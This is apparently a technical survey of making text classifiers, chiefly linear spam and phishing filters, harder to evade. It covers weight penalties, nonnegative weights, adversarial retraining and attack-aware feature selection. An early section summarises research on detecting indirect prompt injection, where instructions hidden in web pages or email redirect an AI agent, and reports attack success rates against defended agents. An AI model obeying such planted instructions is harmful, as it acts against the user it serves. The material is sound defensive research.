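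Distance between embeddings is a poor guide to meaning because opposites occur in similar contexts. In a conventionally trained network, Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbors of "good". *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) notes that proper nouns also have similar embeddings but are not interchangeable. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites earlier work in which 56.5% of the attacks changed the sentence's meaning. Spammers can tolerate some of these changes, since replacing an adjective with its opposite may not matter if the offer and the link remain.

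### Training a detector on perturbed embeddings

Training on vectors that match no text might still make a detector harder to evade with real text. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) tested this on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page or email. Their detector examines each sentence and deletes those it classifies as malicious before the agent reads the text.

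A frozen encoder produces 2,048 features for each sentence. Half are the embedding of the sentence alone, and the rest are the difference the sentence makes to the embedding of the user's request and the whole text. A small neural network with two hidden layers uses these features to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious. The training data contained 24,665 sentences.

Liu and colleagues then hardened the detector in two ways. In one, they perturbed the features of malicious sentences within an ℓ∞ budget. The limit for each half of the features was a quarter of that half's average absolute value in the training data, so the budget depended on the scale of the embeddings. In the other, they had a large language model (LLM) paraphrase the malicious instructions in seven styles. The paraphrases are real text, but the LLM wrote them without feedback from the detector.

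The ℓ∞ attack was weaker than PGD with many steps. It started each coordinate at a random point within the limit, took one step of 1.25 times the limit in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clipped the result. The single step left some coordinates short of their bounds. On a linear classifier, it would lower the score by 86% of the largest possible amount on average.

Another LLM tested the detectors by rewriting each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt against the defended agent as feedback. The table gives results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more complex AgentDyn. Each cell gives the percentage of user tasks that the agent completed when not under attack, followed by the percentage of attacks that achieved their goal. The proportion α is the weight of attacked examples in training.

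| α | AgentDojo, ℓ∞ | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDyn, ℓ∞ | AgentDyn, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not hardened) | 57.6 / 8.0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 36.7 / 8.6 | 36.7 / 8.6 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 6.6 | 57.1 / 6.6 | 26.3 / 8.1 | 26.7 / 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 24.7 / 6.9 | 26.1 / 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 1.6 |

Without any defense, the attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time on AgentDojo and 35.1% on AgentDyn. The detector stopped most of these even before hardening. Stronger hardening stopped more of the rest, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The two methods gave nearly the same tradeoff except at larger values of α. With α = 0.1 on AgentDojo, the agent completed 44.0% of tasks after ℓ∞ training and 24.6% after paraphrase training. But paraphrase training already stopped every attack at α = 0.05, so an operator would have no reason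 to raise α further.

Task completion rates on AgentDyn are noisy. The detector deletes a sentence when its estimated probability exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold should preserve more harmless text and help the agent. Yet with the unhardened detector, the agent completed 18% of tasks at a threshold of 0.25, 37% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.75. The 36.7% in the first row is therefore probably lucky, and hardening may explain little of the ten-point drop from that figure.

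Lowering the threshold is a simpler alternative to hardening. On AgentDojo, attack success stayed between 7% and 8% at all three thresholds, while hardening with α = 0.01 reduced it to about 4%. On AgentDyn, lowering the threshold to 0.25 reduced attack success to 6.9%, as much as ℓ∞ training with α = 0.01 did. The evidence that hardening adds something beyond a lower threshold is therefore stronger on AgentDojo, the simpler benchmark.

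Liu and colleagues conclude that training in embedding space can protect against real attacks even if the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any text. This is evidence for linear filters only by analogy, because the neural network Liu and colleagues trained could curve its decision boundary around the perturbed examples, while a linear classifier trained on the same examples can only change its weights w and bias b.

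## Training linear text classifiers that are harder to evade

One unit of the attacker's distance budget can lower a linear filter's score by at most the dual norm of its weight vector w. The filter is therefore hard to evade if its weights and bias give spam messages scores that are large relative to that norm. Ordinary SVM training already tends to increase this ratio.

### A weight penalty as insurance against perturbations

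Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training a linear SVM against worst-case perturbations can be the same as adding a penalty on its weights. The single-message case contains most of the argument. If an adversary can move a training message x with label y by any δ of size at most c, the most damaging move shifts its score by c‖w‖∗ in the wrong direction, where ‖w‖∗ is again the dual norm. The message's hinge loss then changes from max(0, 1 − y·g(x)) to

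max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + c‖w‖∗).

In the six-word filter, the dual norm for an ℓ1 attacker is 2.0, the largest absolute weight. A spam message that scores 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and a perturbation of size c = 0.1 can raise the loss to 0.8, an increase of c‖w‖∗ = 0.2. A message that scores 1.65 has no loss, and the same perturbation lowers its score only to 1.45, so the loss stays at zero. The increase is c‖w‖∗ for a message at or inside the margin, and no more than that for any other message.

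Now suppose the adversary has one budget c for the whole training set, so that the sizes of all the perturbations add up to at most c. However the adversary divides this budget, the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗. Spending it all on a misclassified message achieves that maximum. If no hyperplane separates the training spam from the training ham, every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one message, and so

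worst-case total loss = Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖∗.

When the classes are not separable, the two sides are equal for every w and b, so the same filter minimizes both. Otherwise, the right-hand side is only an upper bound. The standard SVM penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm instead of the norm, but Xu and colleagues note that this only changes the constant in front of the penalty. In the usual notation, a smaller C corresponds to a larger perturbation budget.

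Spammers can edit every message they send, so the theorem's single budget shared across all messages doesn't describe them well. Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each message too cautious because it allows the worst change to every message at once, which is a fair objection when the perturbations are random noise. The theorem also doesn't account for the fact that spammers leave legitimate messages alone and must keep features within their valid ranges. A designer can use the theorem to decide which norm to penalize, but has to find the strength of the penalty by testing.

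### Matching the penalty to the attacker

Each kind of attacker calls for a different penalty.

| Attacker's budget | Penalty on the weights | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight | evens them out |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2, the Euclidean length | shrinks them all, large ones most |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1, the sum of absolute weights | sets many to zero |

Suppose "meeting" and "agenda" always occur together in the training mail, and the filter needs a combined weight of −2 for them. It can put −2 on "meeting" and nothing on "agenda", or −1 on each. Both choices give every training message the same score, but a spammer who adds "meeting" alone lowers the spam score by 2 in the first case and by 1 in the second. The ℓ∞ penalty is 2 for the first choice and 1 for the second, so training with it favors the even weights. The ℓ1 penalty is 2 for both, so a slight difference between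 the words could lead training to put all the weight on one of them. Engineers often use the ℓ1 penalty because it yields small, fast models, but it is the wrong penalty against someone who changes a few words.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on TREC 2007 email, using the presence or absence of 200 words as features. They drew 500 ham and 500 spam messages at random, trained on half, attacked the spam in the other half with full knowledge of the weights, and averaged five such runs. They trained SVMs with five penalties: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, the elastic net (a mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2) and one they designed. As the number of changed words grew, the partial area under the ROC curve, for false-positive rates up to 10%, fell most slowly for the ℓ∞ SVM, as the theorem predicts for an ℓ1 attacker. However, each run's test set had only about 250 ham messages, so the partial area depends on only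 about 25 of them.

The ℓ∞ penalty has a practical drawback. It depends only on the largest weight, so once one word has a weight of 1, every other word can have any weight up to 1 at no extra cost. Even words that say almost nothing about spam then keep nonzero weights, and a phone or an embedded device has to store and process them all. Demontis and colleagues' own penalty adds a charge for each word:

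(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

The penalty is called octagonal because, with two features, weights with the same penalty form an octagon. With ρ = 0.5, putting all the weight on "meeting" has a penalty of 2 and sharing it with "agenda" has a penalty of 1.5, so training still favors the even split. But a nearly useless third word with a weight of 0.3 now adds 0.15 to the penalty, so training will probably set that weight to zero. Lowering ρ makes the filter sparser and easier to evade. In the experiments, the octagonal SVM was much sparser than the ℓ∞ SVM and only slightly less secure.

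### Is evenness a measure of security?

To tune their classifiers, Demontis and colleagues scored the evenness of the weights as

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞),

where d is the number of features. E is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value and 1/d if only one is nonzero. For the six-word filter it is 7.5/(6 × 2.0), or about 0.63. On PDF malware, the octagonal SVM had a lower E than the standard SVM and was still harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues explain that the PDF attacker could only add features, whereas E counts every weight.

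Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear spam filters on 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between a similar measure of weight evenness and the average number of words an attacker had to change. They suggest that the measure fails because it uses only the weights and ignores the data.

A filter with more even weights can be easier to evade. If every weight is 1 or −1 and a spam message scores 1.5, the attacker needs to change only two words. If the largest weight is 2 and the message scores 5, the attacker needs to change at least three, although the weights may be far less even. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which balances the penalty against the training loss, because the loss keeps the spam scores high. The correlation may also be missing simply because the evenness of the 200 filters' weights hardly varied, which could happen if the filters differed only in their training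 samples.

### Choosing words with the attacker in mind

Designers often cut the vocabulary to save time and memory, which can leave a filter just as accurate but easier to evade. Several words that each indicated ham give way to one with a larger weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore select words by maximizing

G(θ) + λS(θ),

where θ is the set of selected words, G is the filter's accuracy in cross-validation, S is the average number of changes needed to evade it, and λ sets the balance. Their program starts with no words. At each step it tries adding every remaining word, retrains the filter, attacks it, and keeps the word that gives the highest total.

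The spam experiment used a sample of 5,000 TREC 2007 emails, half for training and half for testing, and the procedure was repeated five times. It compared ordinary and adversarial selection of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words from 500 candidates. The value of λ was chosen from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 was the highest that lowered detection by at most one percentage point at a 1% false-positive rate.

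Without an attack, the two methods did not differ significantly. When the attacker changed between 1 and 20 words, adversarial selection always detected significantly more spam, both against an attacker who knew the weights and against one who used a surrogate trained on 500 emails. But even the attacker with the surrogate could evade the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words, if they knew which words the filter used.

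Selecting 100 words from 500 requires evaluating 45,050 candidate sets. With fivefold cross-validation, this means training and attacking about 225,000 filters, before any tuning of C. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers usually select features offline, so the computing time may not matter much. It would matter, however, if the selection started from the full 20,000-word vocabulary.

### Weights that can't be negative

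A more drastic defense leaves the classifier with no good words at all. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) requires every weight to be zero or more. The bias then has to be negative, or the filter would label everything spam. If features are never negative either, adding a word can't lower the score. The only change to training is to set any negative weight to zero after each gradient step.

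In the six-word filter, this sets the weights of "meeting", "project" and "regards" to zero, so padding a message with them no longer helps the spammer. With a bias of −1.3, the toy spam message scores 0.85 and the colleague's note scores −0.3, so both are still labelled correctly. But the filter can no longer use words as evidence that a message is legitimate. If the value of "free" in the note were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the filter would block it, however much the rest of the note was about project meetings. The original filter would have scored it −0.6 and let it through.

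Against a spammer who can add every word in a binary vocabulary, a filter with negative weights does no better than one restricted to nonnegative weights. Suppose "meeting" has a weight of −1.8. Under the full attack every spam message contains it, so the designer could set the weight to zero and lower the bias by 1.8 without changing any attacked spam score. Ham scores would stay the same or fall. The nonnegativity constraint therefore suits an attacker who can add unlimited words, but it is probably too strict for one who can add only ten.

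Fleshman and colleagues tested logistic regression on the 10,000 commonest words in two email collections, TREC 2006 with 37,822 messages and TREC 2007 with 75,419. They compared a filter trained with an ℓ1 penalty and one with nonnegative weights. An attacker who knew the weights got every spam message past the first filter by adding the same seven words in 2006 and the same four in 2007. Against the second, adding words never worked. The cost shows up in the results without an attack:

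| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Share of spam caught | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ℓ1 penalty | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| 2006, nonnegative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| 2007, ℓ1 penalty | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2007, nonnegative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

About two thirds of the mail in both collections is spam, so a filter that blocked everything would be about 66% accurate. For their malware detectors, Fleshman and colleagues argue that most of the loss is missed malware, which antivirus companies tolerate better than false alarms. On email, the constraint causes filters both to miss spam and to block ham. If the test mail had the same proportion of spam as the full collections, the nonnegative filters blocked about 15% of ham in 2006 and 7% in 2007. Few operators would accept either rate, and the lower areas under the ROC curve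 mean that moving the threshold can't recover the loss.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest running an ordinary filter most of the time and switching to the constrained one during an attack. The switch would need its own protection, since a spammer who avoided triggering it would face only the ordinary filter. The constraint also does not stop a spammer from removing words. In the toy filter, lowering "free" by 0.43, for instance by misspelling some of its occurrences, is enough to evade detection. Fleshman and colleagues accept this, but argue that forcing attackers to rewrite messages instead of padding them is useful in itself.

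### How length normalization breaks the guarantee

The guarantee requires that adding a word never lowers another feature. Fleshman and colleagues found that one of their malware detectors did not meet this requirement, because it pads every file to a fixed length with a special symbol. The detector had learned to treat that symbol as weak evidence of malware. Adding bytes to a file displaced some of the padding, which let 0.6% of the attacked files evade detection.

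The problem is much worse with length-normalized TF-IDF. As the earlier example showed, padding a message with zero-weight words shrinks its spam features until the score turns negative.

In general, let v be the message's vector before normalization. If the spammer adds words of zero weight whose own vector has length a, the score becomes

w·v / √(‖v‖² + a²) − |b|.

The first term shrinks towards zero as a grows, while |b| stays fixed, so every spam message evades the filter after enough padding. The spammer needs vocabulary words with zero weight, and the constraint creates them by giving zero weight to the words that indicated ham. To get the guarantee, a designer has to apply the constraint to binary features, counts or undivided TF-IDF values. The constraint has no direct counterpart for averaged word embeddings, where adding any word lowers some coordinates.

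### Training on attacked messages

Adversarial training makes no assumption about which weights are safe. It attacks the filter during training and teaches it to label the results as spam. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, give a simple version:

1. Train the filter.
2. Compute the attacker's best response for every spam message in the training set.
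3. Add the responses that are new to the training set, labelled as spam.
4. Retrain, and repeat until no new vectors appear.

In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. Once it stops, the training set already contains the best attack on every training message. The final training loss includes the loss on every attacked message plus the losses on the other copies, which can't be negative, so it is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any such filter could achieve under attack. This argument depends on finding the true best attack, which can be computed exactly for a linear filter, whereas a search on a nonlinear model may miss it.

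A designer of a linear SVM can even skip the simulated attacks. If each spam message has its own budget d_max and the ham stays as it is, the single-message formula gives the total worst-case loss directly:

Σ over ham of max(0, 1 + g(xᵢ)) + Σ over spam of max(0, 1 − g(xᵢ) + d_max‖w‖∗).

This function is convex in w and b, so standard solvers can minimize it. If features are restricted to ranges, the largest possible drop in each message's score replaces d_max‖w‖∗, and the problem stays convex.

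Li and colleagues tested retraining on Enron emails with 2,000 relative word frequencies. Their attacker has no fixed budget but weighs a lower score against a penalty for changing the features. When the penalty was small, the attack badly degraded ordinary logistic regression and linear SVMs, while the retrained versions performed about equally well at every penalty level. On handwritten digits, retraining did not noticeably reduce accuracy without an attack.

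Testing against an attacker of this kind can make a filter look more robust than it is. Dividing all the weights and the bias by ten leaves every label unchanged, but the attacker then gains only a tenth as much from each edit and so makes smaller edits. Testing with a fixed distance budget avoids this problem. Li and colleagues also ran such a test on naive Bayes, an RBF SVM and a neural network, and reported similar results.

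They also tried a model of human attackers, built from an earlier experiment in which people edited ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM. Retraining the filter against this model made it better at catching the emails that people had written. The human attackers were much weaker than the optimized attack, which suggests that worst-case tests overstate the danger from people working by hand, though ten emails is a small sample.

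Rota Bulò and colleagues treat training as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the classifier nor the attacker gains by changing strategy alone. They prove that exactly one equilibrium exists under certain conditions.

### Does feature-space hardening stop real attacks?

All these methods, except the test with human attackers, train against altered feature vectors, many of which don't correspond to any message. Experiments have so far given conflicting results on whether a filter trained this way resists real edits to messages.

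In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) used iterative retraining to harden RBF SVMs that detect PDF malware. They then attacked the classifiers with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files and checks in a sandbox that the malware still works. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade detection.

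| Detector | Not hardened | Feature-space attack | Same, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (6,087 binary features) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (961 binary features) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R (135 real-valued features) | 2% | 100% | not applicable | 96% |

SL2013 and Hidost use features of a file's structure, while PDFRate-R uses its content and metadata. Feature-space training was enough to make PDFRate-R robust to the real attack, though it reduced detection at low false-positive rates. It made SL2013 and Hidost much less robust than training on the real attack did.

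The fourth column uses what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, meaning that changing any one of them alone would break the malware. They found eight in SL2013 and seven in Hidost, and prevented the simulated attacker from changing them. Without this restriction, the simulated attacker can delete the malicious part of a file, and the detector is then trained to classify a harmless vector as malware. That is probably why the restriction also improved accuracy on unaltered files.

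Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find the conserved features. A linear SVM with an ℓ1 penalty, tuned to keep eight features of SL2013, kept only three conserved ones and was easy to evade. Expert judgment isn't fully reliable either. Fixing only the features that involve JavaScript gave 100% robustness for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost.

Training on the real attack gave the best results in the table but didn't generalize. Against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, most detectors trained on EvadeML missed every file, while those trained with conserved features caught them all. Tong and colleagues suggest that the presence of a web address or an attachment could serve as a conserved feature for spam filters, though they didn't test this. Many legitimate emails also contain links, so a filter can't rely on such a feature alone.

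The evidence on text comes from neural networks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on texts altered by one of two attacks. DeepWordBug, which they class as unrealistic, introduces typing errors, and TextFooler substitutes synonyms. They then attacked each model with TextFooler and measured its accuracy on the altered texts.

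| Texts | Not hardened | Hardened on typing errors | Hardened on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on typing errors helped a little, and training on four times as many helped no further. In spam, the distinction between realistic and unrealistic attacks would be less clear, since misspelling "Viagra" is a very realistic attack. More generally, a filter trained to resist one kind of edit may be little better at resisting another.

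In a second experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained detectors of botnet traffic on PGD examples, none of which satisfied the constraints of real network traffic. These detectors resisted every realistic attack, including on a dataset where the detector without this training had resisted none. On Windows malware, training on unrealistic examples gave little or no protection.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by whether the two kinds of attack push examples in similar directions and by similar amounts. This fits the malware results but doesn't explain why hardening worked less well for text than for botnets. The directions were about equally similar in both, with average cosines of 0.89 and 0.92 for text and 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, and the sizes of the changes matched better for text. For text, they add that the typing errors occupied a smaller region of the model's internal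 representation than the synonyms did. How much of that representation the attacks cover may therefore matter more than their average direction.

### Would a different model help?

If hardening a linear filter reduces its accuracy so much, an operator might prefer to replace it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) compared logistic regression on TF-IDF features with DistilBERT. They combined six public collections into 82,255 emails, 52% of them phishing, and used 80% for training. The linear model had 20,000 features for single words and word pairs. They trained DistilBERT on 50,000 of the emails for two rounds.

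They tested both models on ordinary held-out mail, on 5,000 synthetic phishing emails, and on 275 altered emails published in 2023, of which 163 were phishing. Four attack programs, including DeepWordBug and TextFooler, produced the alterations.

| Test | TF-IDF and logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary mail | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy, synthetic phishing | 85.0% | 89.0% |
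| Accuracy, altered mail | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| Altered phishing caught | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| Altered legitimate mail let through | 30.4% | 24.1% |

Ahmed and Pourmoafi conclude that accuracy on ordinary mail did not predict robustness, and that neither model was meaningfully more robust. On altered mail, the two models' error totals differed by a single email. But each model was wrong on about 25 emails that the other got right, so combining them might help.

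Most of the fall to 64% comes from wrongly blocked legitimate emails, which don't count as evasion because spammers have no reason to alter other people's legitimate mail. The linear model missed 21 phishing emails and blocked 78 legitimate ones, while DistilBERT missed 15 and blocked 85. The relevant measure of evasion is the share of phishing emails caught, which fell by 12 percentage points for the linear model and 8 for DistilBERT. The difference between the models is six emails out of 163, and each model was trained only once.

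Ahmed and Pourmoafi also report no results for the same 275 emails before alteration, so the drop may come partly from testing on a source of mail that was not in the models' training data. The unfamiliar source could explain why both models blocked so much legitimate mail.

The alterations also weren't aimed at the two models, since the altered emails were three years old. An attacker who targets the model itself does far more damage. TextFooler, attacking DistilBERT directly, left the unhardened versions in Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments with an accuracy of 5% to 16%, although on other kinds of text. Replacing the linear model means the attacker can no longer compute an exact solution, but these results give no reason to think that it prevents evasion.
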